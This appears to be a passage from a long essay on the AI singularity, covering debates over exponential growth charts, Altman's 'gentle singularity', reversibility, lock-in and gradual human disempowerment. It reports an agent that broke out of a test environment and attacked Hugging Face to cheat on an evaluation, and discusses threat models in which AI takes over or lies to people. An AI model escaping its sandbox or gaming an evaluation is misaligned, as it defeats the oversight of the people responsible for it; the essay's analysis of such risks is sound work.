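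In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalled asking three years earlier whether an AI that could win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a human can. Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, had said that winning gold would be just another benchmark, and he was right. People have already once overestimated what success in mathematics implies about other abilities. Patel admits that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. His case depends on AI research being more like mathematics than video editing, and on the models that research produces being good at everything.

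Mathematics shows that a field can go from slight AI involvement to hundreds of new results in under a year. This makes a sudden change in AI research more plausible than it was in 2025, but it provides little evidence about the step after that. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and Erdil had both seen what happened in mathematics, yet they disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert was before 2029. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reported that Kokotajlo put the chance at more than 50% and Erdil put it at 20%.

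### When two changes count as one

How many transitions there have been depends on how one counts. Someone could call farming one transition, or eleven, or thousands if every village counts. For managing risk, a useful rule is that a later change is a stage of an earlier one if it meets two conditions:

- Without the earlier change, the later one would have come much later or not at all.
- Once the earlier change had happened, the later one followed so quickly and surely that nobody had a real chance to prevent it.

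If either condition fails, the changes are separate.

Farming in Mexico and farming in China are separate events, because each would have happened without the other. Cotton mills in Rhode Island were a stage of the British Industrial Revolution. Slater could not have built them without what he had learned in Derbyshire, and Parliament tried and failed to keep the technology in Britain. The second condition is needed because almost everything depends on something earlier. Factories needed farmers to feed their workers, but people farmed for more than 10,000 years before anyone built a factory, so industry was not a stage of farming.

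The rule is hard to apply when nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Oceans kept early farmers apart, which provided something like an experiment, but AI companies have no such barrier between them. If OpenAI had never worked on mathematics, Anthropic would probably have produced similar results, perhaps a few months later, so stopping one company would probably have delayed the change without preventing it.

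The rule also covers only how changes begin, and a change can fail in a different pattern from the one in which it began. Farming came to Britain from the continent, but British farmers could give up cereals while people elsewhere kept growing them. Hospitals that adopted the same AI model years apart could still fail together.

Under this rule, neither the change in mathematics nor the change in AI research is a stage of the other. A company doesn't need a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to train a better model. Both changes come from the same few families of models, much as farming on several continents may have come from one change in the climate. The difference is that people can decide whether to release a model.

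The more important question is whether changes in medicine, law, manufacturing and war would be stages of the automation of AI research. If Patel is right, they would follow within a few years and almost nobody could stay out, so they would count as one transition. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, each field would still have to work out how to use the new models and could refuse them, so there would be many transitions. The first few fields to follow mathematics should provide some evidence if we record how long each one takes to change after a capable model becomes available, and whether any hospital, court or army that decides to wait can still do so a few years later.

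## Whether people living through a singularity would notice it

People may need such records because they may not notice a transition while they are in it. In the many-transitions picture, most changes feel ordinary to those inside them, and some writers think the singularity itself would feel ordinary too. They often run together three claims:

- The curve is smooth, so progress never jumps.
- The experience is ordinary, so daily life feels normal throughout.
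- The new state is comprehensible, so people can understand the world they end up in.

A change can be smooth, feel ordinary, or be understood by the people living through it, and any of these can be true without the others. In March 2020 coronavirus infections in many countries rose along a fairly smooth exponential curve, but hardly anybody found the month ordinary. OpenAI's mass release of mathematics papers in October 2026 was a sudden jump, but for most people it was an ordinary day. Paying with a phone feels ordinary to millions of people who have no idea how it works. People in a bombed city understand what is happening to them, but it doesn't feel ordinary.

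### Why the singularity always looks near

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, defended the claims about smoothness and ordinariness in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay he posted on his blog, The Technium, in 2006 and again in 2026. He began with how exponential growth looks on a chart. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years, and someone plots the last thirty years of it with today's value at the top of the page. The last ten years take up 97% of the height, so the curve looks almost flat for two decades and then rises steeply. A chart drawn ten years earlier, or a century later, would have the same shape. The steep part always comes just before the date of drawing, and those same years look flat on charts drawn much later. Kelly concluded that the singularity is an illusion that moves with the observer.

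An exponential curve has no knee, although Kurzweil said in his 2002 dialogue with Max More that exponential growth starts slowly and becomes explosive past "the knee of the curve". Where the curve seems to bend depends on the scale chosen for the graph.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He said he was comparing it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that outsiders can't easily see past, not to a point of infinite growth. But he argued that smooth growth can have explosive effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled three times from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later the network doubled three times from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The two periods look identical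 on a logarithmic chart, but the second affected far more people.

This reply limits what Kelly's argument can show. Although the slope of an exponential curve can't single out a date, the curve does reach any given level on a particular date. Kurzweil estimated that a computer would need at most 10¹⁶ calculations per second to recreate every region of the human brain. The date when computers first reach that speed stays the same however often anyone redraws the chart. Whether they would then think like people is a separate and much harder question.

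### Who was right about the chart

The two men also disagreed about a particular chart in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. It shows the great events in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis gives how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis gives how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step divides the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line. The writer Kevin Drum had carried the line on towards the present day, and Kelly thought the result put the singularity at this very moment. He added that Benjamin Franklin would have found the same thing in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but anyone of the time will do.)

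Kurzweil was right to call extending the line to the present "utterly invalid". On a logarithmic axis, the marks for years before the present run ten, one, a tenth, a hundredth and so on, and never reach zero. Anyone who extends the line to the present is therefore predicting an endless series of great events within the past year, because of the choice of axis rather than any historical evidence.

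But Kurzweil had misread his own data. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, analysed one version of the chart and found that the events don't follow an exponential, as Kurzweil had always said. They follow a hyperbola, which in round numbers is:

great events per year = 2 / (2029 − year)

An exponential never becomes infinite, but this formula does, in 2029. It also looks different from different dates:

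| Year | Rate of great events | Years left until 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| AD 29 | one per 1,000 years | 2,000 |
| 1829 | one per 100 years | 200 |
| 2009 | one per 10 years | 20 |

In any of these years, someone who knew that growth had this form could have measured the growth rate and divided 2 by it to get the number of years left. All three observers would have arrived at 2029. Unlike Kelly's mirage, which stays the same distance from the traveller, this date gets a year closer every year. The same is true of any growth with p above 1 in the growth equation, so Kelly's argument fails for the kind of growth that an intelligence explosion would need.

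The formula also contradicts his example of Franklin. It puts great events about 120 years apart in 1790, whereas a line pointing at 1800 would have put them only five years apart. Franklin's chart would therefore have levelled off, and he could have seen that the end was more than two centuries away.

This assumes that Franklin would have picked the same events. People remember recent events best and tend to think them important, so he might have filled the end of his chart with inventions from his own lifetime, and the line might have pointed at 1800 after all. The physicist Alexander Panov made a list from different sources, and it gives a date of 2027. But Panov and Theodore Modis, whose list Kurzweil had used, both published in the early 2000s, so they looked back from almost the same point. A list written in 1800 would be a better test.

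Korotayev's almost perfect fit is also less impressive than it looks, because the gap after an event can't be longer than the time from that event to the end of the list. Over billions of years, the two are bound to shrink together. Korotayev himself expects change to start slowing down around 2029, not to explode. According to *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity*, world population stopped following von Foerster's curve in the mid-1960s, about sixty years before the curve's end date.

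### How a transition feels from inside

Kelly thought his argument about perception was more important than the one about charts. He held that when a new level of organisation appears, only those who have reached it can see it. In his example, a neuron cannot imagine a mind. As neurons accumulated and formed an alert mind, each would have noticed only more neurons slowly gathering.

Kelly also told a joke about cavemen sitting around a fire 100,000 years ago. One announces that they are all talking, and the others ask what he means by talking. Kelly argued that this scene could never have happened, because people could recognise language only once they had it. He expected life over the next hundred years to seem just as ordinary while something new took shape. So he accepted that the curve is smooth and the experience ordinary, but thought people could not comprehend the new state until they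 were in it.

Both of Kelly's illustrations depend on observers who could not have noticed anything. A neuron cannot perceive its surroundings, and people without language can't remark on its absence. People who can write and keep statistics are much better able to notice change. Thomas Carlyle called his own time the "Age of Machinery" in 1829, a year before the first railway between two cities opened. In August 1945, people all over the world learned within a day or so that a new kind of weapon existed. Kelly may well be right about changes that take many generations, as language probably did, but the change in mathematics took months, and mathematicians noticed it.

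A change that takes one lifetime is a harder case. The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson claimed that the singularity had already happened and that "We missed it." His mother grew up in a small Kentucky town, an overnight steamboat trip from the nearest city. She first heard the singer Caruso on a record, later heard Roosevelt live on the radio, and flew to New York for Bisson's wedding. Near the end of her life, when her mind often went back to her childhood, he drove her past the neon signs outside the town, and she asked, "What happened here?" She seems not to have grasped how much had changed until she lost track of the gradual steps in between.

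Bisson also thought that progress had since flattened out, and that computers would only ever tell people what people had told them to. The second claim looks wrong given the proofs of 2026. But his mother's story is decent evidence that a life can change beyond recognition without feeling abnormal at any one moment.

In a 2004 talk for the Long Now Foundation, the novelist Bruce Sterling predicted that people living after a singularity would not feel "post" anything and would find most things banal. He also predicted many messy singularities on different schedules. He looked for singularity-like events in the past, and his examples suggest that how momentous a change feels is a poor guide to how much it matters. The atomic bomb was sudden and changed the world, yet people came to treat it as one problem among many. LSD felt world-changing to those who took it, but by 2004 it had mostly disappeared.

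### The gentle singularity and its critics

In June 2025 Altman made much the same argument about AI in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that the takeoff had started, but that the world was so far much less weird than it seemed it should be. People are amazed that an AI can write a beautiful paragraph and soon ask when it will write a novel, so "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". He argued that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but is one smooth curve. As evidence, he asked readers to compare how the AI of 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how the five years had felt. He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, and that living through the change would probably feel "impressive but manageable".

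Fortune (2025) took the title of Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" to mean that he expected a slow or fairly slow takeoff. But he also considered that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. In the essay, "gentle" describes people's experience of the change better than its speed.

*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (Faster, Please) pointed out that Altman is not a disinterested observer. As the head of an AI company, he gains if the public expects superintelligence to be manageable. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, and Zvi Mowshowitz went through it almost line by line in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*.

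Mowshowitz answered that having superintelligence would make the world weird, but being close to it would not, so the calm of 2025 is to be expected whether or not the next stage is gentle. He also disputed Altman's claim that "most of us" were used to AI. Most people on Earth were not, and Mowshowitz, who writes about AI for a living, had not found time to learn everything the latest models could do. People seemed used to AI because they ignored most of it. People also had families and lakes in 1000 BC, so still having them is compatible with great change.

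His most serious objection was to Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything. They can't adapt to something that kills them or takes away what they need to survive. They may also be unable to compete with something far more capable. Altman pointed to the new jobs that people found after the Industrial Revolution, but steam engines could not also do those new jobs. Up to 2025, people had adapted only to AI systems that they could switch off and that were worse than experts at most work.

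In July 2026, Sam Altman announced that the singularity had begun. "This is the moment," he added, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The week before, an agent powered by two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group objected that in a singularity an AI would also set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. These models were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down.

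An AI could clearly pass or fail Jackson's test, but Altman's version is much harder to check. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that if the singularity begins while people are still in control and life seems normal, each new ability can count as another sign of its arrival. It is hard to think of anything that would count as a sign that it had not arrived. Gary Marcus thinks it has not arrived and, according to The Week, doubts that there will ever be a "single magic moment" that later generations call the singularity. He and Altman disagree about much else, but both think nobody should expect an obvious starting point.

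Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, replied that today's AI can't make itself smarter. Training fixes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, and they don't change while it runs. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Making a smarter one requires another training run, which people have to start. Riemer and Peter also deny that human and machine intelligence can be measured on a single scale. AI beats nearly everyone at drafting a contract but fails at some things any child can do. They think the break-in was a failure of OpenAI's security, and that people see it as an awakening because the models talk like humans.

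The point about fixed parameters is true but doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Good's argument requires machines to design better machines, and a model can do that without changing itself, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did when it post-trained Luna. More importantly, people still start each training run and choose its goals. But a company could hand over those decisions one at a time, and its staff might feel no different on the day they handed over the last one. The point about the ladder is also right, though an AI could be worse than a child at some things and still transform the world if it were good enough at research or hacking.

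### Goldfish, butterflies and people

Vinge thought that people would find posthumans as hard to understand as goldfish find people. Hanson disputed this comparison in the 1998 symposium, arguing that a goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of any abstract thought, not because it is a certain number of steps below them. People have a general language and several sciences of the mind, so they can understand a great deal about minds very different from their own. When something is too complex for one person, a group can often manage it. Hanson thought the future becomes gradually harder to foresee, with no sharp limit beyond which people can foresee nothing.

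In the email debate that followed, Hal Finney argued that even insects do better than the comparison suggests. Butterflies avoid people, as they avoid other large animals, and lice and cockroaches thrive by living with humans. An insect's instincts cover only a few features of the world, but these are enough for it to cope with humans fairly well. People might likewise predict some simple things about a superintelligence without understanding its thoughts. This is only slightly reassuring, because instincts that protect a butterfly from a hand or a net don't protect it from insecticide.

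Vinge settled for the weaker claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson accepted that Vinge had never literally meant "unknowable" and said it was hard to object to the new wording.

Hanson had the stronger argument about what people could understand in principle. But understanding also takes time and someone willing to explain. Damien Sullivan, who took a similar view to Hanson, likened a superintelligence and a human to computers with 16 megabytes and 4 kilobytes of memory. He meant that they would be the same kind of machine. But the larger computer has about 4,000 times as much memory, and the smaller one can't run most of its programs. Mathematicians may feel similarly limited when reading OpenAI's longer papers. A superintelligence might also refuse to explain itself, or lie. People could then understand a decision only long after it had taken effect.

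If people become posthuman in stages, as in More's account of the singularity, their minds could improve as the world becomes harder to follow. More expected the change to be extremely fast "historically, if not subjectively". Kurzweil agreed that enhanced people could follow changes that nobody could follow today. He said the latest changes would always make sense to someone, though possibly only to a superintelligence.

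That last qualification matters because anyone who could not enhance their mind, or chose not to, would understand less and less. More's account also depends on people changing along with the machines, but human brains are no better than they were in 2002.

### Why feeling normal doesn't mean being safe

Even if Kelly and Altman are right that life would feel ordinary throughout, that wouldn't show that people were safe. The event horizon, which Kurzweil and Altman both chose as their metaphor, illustrates this. According to general relativity, an astronaut who falls into a large enough black hole feels nothing unusual on crossing the horizon, but can never get out again.

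People mostly judge a danger against what they are used to. If a danger grew by 20% a year, each year would seem only a little worse than the one before, but after twenty years the danger would be 38 times as great. People could lose influence over their institutions in the same way, without the loss feeling alarming in any one year.

The people who say that everything is fine are also a biased sample. A company that replaces a third of its translators with AI and then surveys its translators will hear only from those who kept their jobs. Survivorship bias in the record of past transitions affects judgements about extinction too. Someone might start out thinking that the annual risk of extinction is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%. The chance of surviving ten years is 60% at the higher risk and 99% at the lower. After surviving those ten years, this person should still give the higher risk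 a probability of 38%. Arguably even that is too low, because only survivors can do the calculation.

How a change feels also depends on how close someone is to it. In the autumn of 2026, many young mathematicians were reconsidering their careers while most other people noticed nothing. Outsiders may miss a change that is about to reach them, as Indian weavers could not see the British mills that would take their customers. But insiders can overestimate a change. Anthropic's staff, for example, estimated that AI's effect on their own work was far larger than the speed-up METR found for the company.

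Alarm is therefore a poor trigger for action. It might come too late, or people might be alarmed by something that proves harmless to the course of history, as LSD was. It would be better to choose a measurable quantity in advance and decide what level of it should prompt action.

That level has to leave enough time to respond. Kurzweil's network doubled every year, so a government that needed three years to write rules, and wanted them in place by the time the network reached 10 million nodes, would have had to start at 1.25 million. Where something doubles every three months, as AI's efficiency at choosing experiments has in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, a response that takes a year has to start at a sixteenth of the dangerous level. If the growth has a finite end date, each doubling takes less time than the last, and even starting at a sixteenth is too late.

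Whoever sets such a threshold should also write down the reasons for it. By the time the measurement reaches the threshold, people will have grown used to living just below it and will be tempted to raise it.

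## What makes a change reversible, and why slow change can be final

A threshold for action is only useful if people who reach it can still undo the change, and the speed of a change is a poor guide to whether they can. Ecologists also have to separate speed from reversibility. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) first defines a tipping point broadly, as a state in which a small change in conditions can change a system a great deal. It then notes that many definitions also require the change to be abrupt and irreversible.

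### Reversible and recoverable

A change is irreversible if nothing close to the earlier state can be restored without unbearable expense or sacrifice. An irreversible change may still be recoverable, meaning that people can reach an acceptable state and can still correct later mistakes. The earthquake that destroyed most of Lisbon in 1755 was irreversible but recoverable. Nobody could bring back the dead or the old city, but the survivors rebuilt Lisbon on a new plan and the Portuguese went on running their own affairs.

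The definition includes the ability to correct later mistakes because people can be comfortable without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people are numerous and prosperous but have no meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. By its definition, they are permanently disempowered only if they have also permanently lost every realistic means of regaining that influence. A country under military occupation has very little say in its own affairs but may regain it, as France did in 1944. Whether a situation is recoverable therefore depends on what people could still do to regain influence, as well as on how much they have today.

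Four questions help with any particular change:

- Who can undo it?
- What would that cost?
- Until when could they do it?
- What would stay lost even if they succeeded?

Governments could reopen schools after the 2020 closures whenever they chose, and cheaply, because the teachers and buildings were still there. Only the missed learning stayed lost. Most changes are harder to undo, often because no one person or organisation can undo them alone.

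### Lock-in and the difficulty of acting together

Most of the world's railways have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. George Stephenson, who built the line from Liverpool to Manchester that others copied, kept that gauge from a coal tramway he had worked on. According to Puffert's *Path dependence*, engineers have usually preferred a wider gauge. Path dependence means that an outcome depends on earlier events as well as on present conditions. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which a choice has become so costly to change that it persists whatever people later want.

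The economist Paul David gave three conditions that together produce lock-in. First, the parts of a system have to fit one another, as wheels fit track. A railway company can't change its track to a different gauge a little at a time, because its trains would not run on the new part. Second, the system has to become more useful as more people adopt it. Third, people must have invested in things they can't easily convert or resell.

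W. Brian Arthur, another economist, showed how a small early lead can decide which of two competing techniques wins. Suppose some people prefer technique A and others prefer B. The first user gets a payoff of 10 from the preferred technique or 8 from the other, and a technique's payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who already use it. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, even people who prefer B get a higher payoff from A, so every new user chooses A and B never catches up. Chance may decide which technique gets that lead.

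In another version of Arthur's model, everyone ends up with the worse technique, A. A gives each user a return of 10 at first, rising by 1 for every ten users, while B's return starts at 4 and rises by 3. With 90 users, B would return 31 and A 19. But B is worse than A until it has 30 users, so nobody wants to be one of the first 30.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that real people can see such a trap coming. The owner of B could sell it below cost until enough people had it, then raise the price. They argued that an inferior choice will last only where replacing it would cost more than the improvement is worth. Puffert answers that people often can't see far enough ahead. Early railway builders wanted to serve one town or region and did not expect their lines to join a national network.

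The later history of railways in the American South supports part of each argument. They used a 5-foot gauge, which became more of a nuisance as trade with the North increased. On 31 May 1886 the railways stopped their trains, and over the next 36 hours workers moved the rails on 13,000 miles of track to a gauge that northern trains could use. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, points out that these companies belonged to a price-fixing cartel, which helped them agree on the change and earn back its cost. The cartel also kept prices up afterwards, so customers saw none of the savings.

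Where nobody could organise such a change, bad arrangements lasted much longer. British railways used tiny, outdated coal wagons until the mid-twentieth century, although Puffert cites an estimate that modern ones would have cut operating costs by about 56%. The mines owned many of the wagons, the law required the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and replacing a few would have saved very little. The wagons disappeared only after the state took over both the mines and the railways. Spain still has its own track gauge because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

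How hard a change is to undo therefore depends on whether anyone can get all the people involved to act at once. But an organisation that can do this may also use its power for other purposes, as the cartel did, and that power can make other mistakes harder to correct.

### Withdrawing a service and recalling a file

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, controls all its own cars, so its service is much easier to withdraw than a railway gauge is to change. It began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025 (CBS News, *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles*). On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into a construction zone in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic.

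California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, until the company shows it has corrected the problem. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day but kept its service on city streets. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 areas, and an expert quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* thought the main loss would be airport trips. Nobody was hurt in the construction zone, and passengers could still drive themselves or call an ordinary taxi.

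Withdrawing a service doesn't guarantee that its makers will fix it. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*, Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, partly because of similar mistakes. It recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed freeway rides in July, but four months later its cars drove into another construction zone. Because the service was easy to stop, the failed repair led to a second suspension rather than a worse accident.

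Publishing a model's weights is at the other extreme. Anyone with the weights, which are the model's parameters, and enough computing power can run the model, copy it, or retrain it to remove its safeguards. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can switch the model off or correct it for every user at once. After publishing them, it can ask websites to take down copies, but it can't delete those on private computers. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them online, and Meta's takedown requests did not reverse the leak.

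Nobody can undo such a release once the first stranger has downloaded the model, but people can still recover from the effects of some releases. If a published model writes convincing scam emails, email companies can improve their filters. If it can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, the only remedy is to build defences against the virus, which may take far longer than making it. Permanence also has a benefit, because no company or government can take a published model away from a hospital or a dissident who relies on it.

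### Why the way back can be longer than the way in

Damage to the ozone layer, which blocks much of the Sun's ultraviolet light, is reversible, but the recovery is slow. Chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans had been destroying the layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments have ended over 99% of the production and use of the controlled chemicals, according to WMO, the United Nations weather agency. If current policies continue, WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 79 years after the treaty. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2025 hole was about 30% smaller than the record hole of 2006. The recovery will not give back the years of health lost by people who have already had skin cancer because of the extra ultraviolet light.

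The recovery is slow because the chemicals stay in the air for decades. Once they are gone, the ozone should return more or less by itself. In a system with hysteresis, however, removing the cause is not enough to reverse the change. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) defines hysteresis as having different tipping points in the two directions. For example, if a thermostat turns the heating on at 18°C and off at 20°C, then at 19°C the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling.

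Human skill may behave like this too. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which heavy use of AI can push people's abilities below a level from which they don't recover when the AI goes away. A simpler model of the same kind can show how this happens. Let z be the share of a country's diagnostic posts held by doctors who can work without AI:

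dz/dt = 0.25·z²·(1 − z) − 0.04·z

The last term represents retirement, which removes 4% of these doctors each year. The first term represents training, which requires vacant posts (1 − z) and several experienced doctors working together (z²). A well-staffed system settles at 80%, where training replaces the doctors who retire. Training and retirement also balance at 20%, but below that level there are too few doctors to train enough replacements, and the skill dies out.

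Now suppose that AI takes over diagnosis and all training stops. Some years later, the hospitals give up the AI and start training doctors again:

| Years without training | Posts still filled | Years to get back to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 15 |
| 20 | 36% | 34 |
| 30 | 24% | 71 |
| 40 | 16% | never |

These invented numbers illustrate how slow change can be final. The decline is 4% every year, and nothing unusual happens in the thirty-fifth year, when the hospitals lose the ability to recover on their own. After that, they would have to bring in enough doctors from somewhere that had kept training them. *Predictive Assistance* likewise concludes that people would have to rebuild the skill directly, for example through apprenticeships and protected practice.

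Waymo's suspension caused little disruption for a similar reason, because nearly every adult in California could still drive. If most people had stopped learning to drive decades earlier, the same order could have left them unable to get to work.

The evidence that AI is already having such an effect on skills is thin. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents another model with two stable states, in which a small difference in AI's capability has a large effect on human ability. At a capability of 0.85, human ability falls to about 0.55 and stays there, but at 0.90 it collapses to about 0.10. The model partly fits the decline in school mathematics scores across rich countries from 2003 to 2022, but that decline has other possible causes and happened before ChatGPT came out.

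### Losing influence without a single event

Jan Kulveit and colleagues applied similar reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function, and that this reason disappears if AI can replace people in nearly every role. Their argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a power-seeking AI.

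Companies need workers and have to pay them, and workers spend their wages, so other companies make what people want to buy. If machines become cheaper and better at most jobs, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't, so managers will be under pressure to replace people they would like to keep. As wages shrink, so does people's share of spending, and a growing part of the economy can end up supplying other companies and their machines.

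Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In rich countries, about half of all tax revenue comes from personal income taxes and social security contributions, mostly on wages. A government that could tax data centres instead, run its offices with AI and police the streets with machines would lose much less from a general strike. It might still hold elections. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people could keep formal authority after losing any real influence.

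Until now, culture has depended on people to create ideas, choose among them and pass them on, so an idea that badly harmed everyone who held it had trouble spreading. If AI systems write most of the news and stories, and keep many people company, ideas can spread because they hold attention or suit the systems that produce them. People might even come to believe that humans should have less influence.

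The three losses are worse together than separately because each removes a remedy for the others. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* describes how people tend to miss this. When warned that workers may lose their economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute the money. When warned that the state may stop needing its citizens, they reply that culture and democratic institutions will protect those citizens. Each reply relies on a system that the same process is weakening.

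A slow loss of influence could be permanent because it takes away the means people would use to reverse it. People normally reverse a bad policy by voting, striking, protesting, or refusing to pay or buy, and most of these methods work because somebody needs their cooperation. As that need declines, those methods become less effective, and people may not notice while they still have time to act.

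*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, concludes that such a tax has to pass before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. It compares a future AI economy to states that depend on oil revenue, including Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is not true of those two countries. Saudi Arabia better illustrates a different danger, since its government shares much of its oil money with citizens who have almost no say in how it governs.

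Norway's experience suggests the outcome isn't inevitable. It was a well-established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and its voters still control the money. This supports putting protections in place early. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so the country has never faced the full problem.

People might also keep some power by owning shares in the companies that own the machines, but only as long as the state kept enforcing their property rights. This again relies on one system to make up for another. The weakest part of the argument is probably its assumption that machines will be able to replace people in nearly everything. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly organisations change, companies and governments will need people for decades, and people will have that long to use their influence.

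### Small harms and a large shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another slow route to permanent disaster, but this one ends suddenly. In what she calls an accumulative risk, a series of smaller harms wears down a society's resilience until some shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. She contrasts this with a decisive risk, which is one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence taking over, that kills everyone or ruins humanity's future.

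Her example, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fake material has made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust the news or their governments riot. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

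Losing resilience can make a society much more likely to collapse. Suppose a healthy society has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of meeting a shock it can't survive, and that shocks become exponentially rarer as they get bigger. If smaller harms halve the size of shock the society can survive, its annual chance of collapse rises to the square root of 1 in 1,000, or about 1 in 32. Shocks would be no more frequent than before, so someone who monitored only the shocks would miss the increased risk.

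Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and gives the coronavirus pandemic as an example of a local crisis that became global. This explains why a collapse might spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. World output fell sharply in 2020 and was back above its earlier level in 2021, partly because vaccines developed in a few countries could reach many others.

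The two accounts have opposite weaknesses. Kulveit and colleagues explain why people might be unable to regain control, but in their account there may never be a crisis that makes everyone see the problem. Kasirzadeh describes a crisis nobody could miss, but her argument that it would be permanent is weaker.

### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts treat people as onlookers. He argues that the accounts model feedback that increases the risk but none that limits it, although disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance.

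That is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh. Her diagram of accumulating risk allows for local recoveries, and she discusses in a footnote the point at which negative feedback can no longer contain the damage. She also mentions citizens who resist government surveillance, but in her example the government responds by increasing it.

Jedlička expects people to organise against AI. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. He accepts that the direct effects of these protests were often short-lived, but points out that AI also threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. He also expects people whose jobs and investments depend on AI to oppose the resistance.

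He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls its companies more tightly. These differences could make a change easier to reverse. In the hospital example, a country that had lost its diagnostic skill could relearn it from one that had kept training doctors. But if the countries that rely most on AI also become much richer or militarily stronger, the others may have to follow them.

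Jedlička's psychological argument relies on reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that seems to be under threat. An AI that looks after people and tells them what to do might provoke it. Yet he also expects many people to become attached to AI. In one experiment he cites, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People who feel this way about a machine may fight any attempt to remove it.

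These reactions could begin long before any superintelligence exists. Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the expectation of a technological one. Expectations have a similar effect in a bank run, when a sound bank fails because its customers believe it will. If enough people came to think superintelligence was close, they might force governments to stop its development, and their belief would keep the prediction from coming true. A response counts as a social singularity only if it is strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest or a delayed regulation would not qualify.

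Expectations can also speed up development, as they did in Vinge's story of two rival military programmes. Jedlička allows for this, so a social singularity could bring the technological one closer. It is also hard to say in advance how strong a response must be to count as a social singularity. Amodei called for a slowdown because of what he expected from AI, but development continued. By Jedlička's standard, his call was probably not a social singularity, though if much stronger action followed, historians might treat it as the start of one.

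The critique gives good reason to doubt that any society would slide smoothly into powerlessness, but it doesn't show that people could regain their influence. Jedlička himself says the outcome of a major conflict over AI is indeterminate, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently. *Modeling revolutions in networked societies* (2025), which draws on the Tunisian uprising, describes this as hysteresis, in which oppression can settle at a higher level after a mass revolt than before it.

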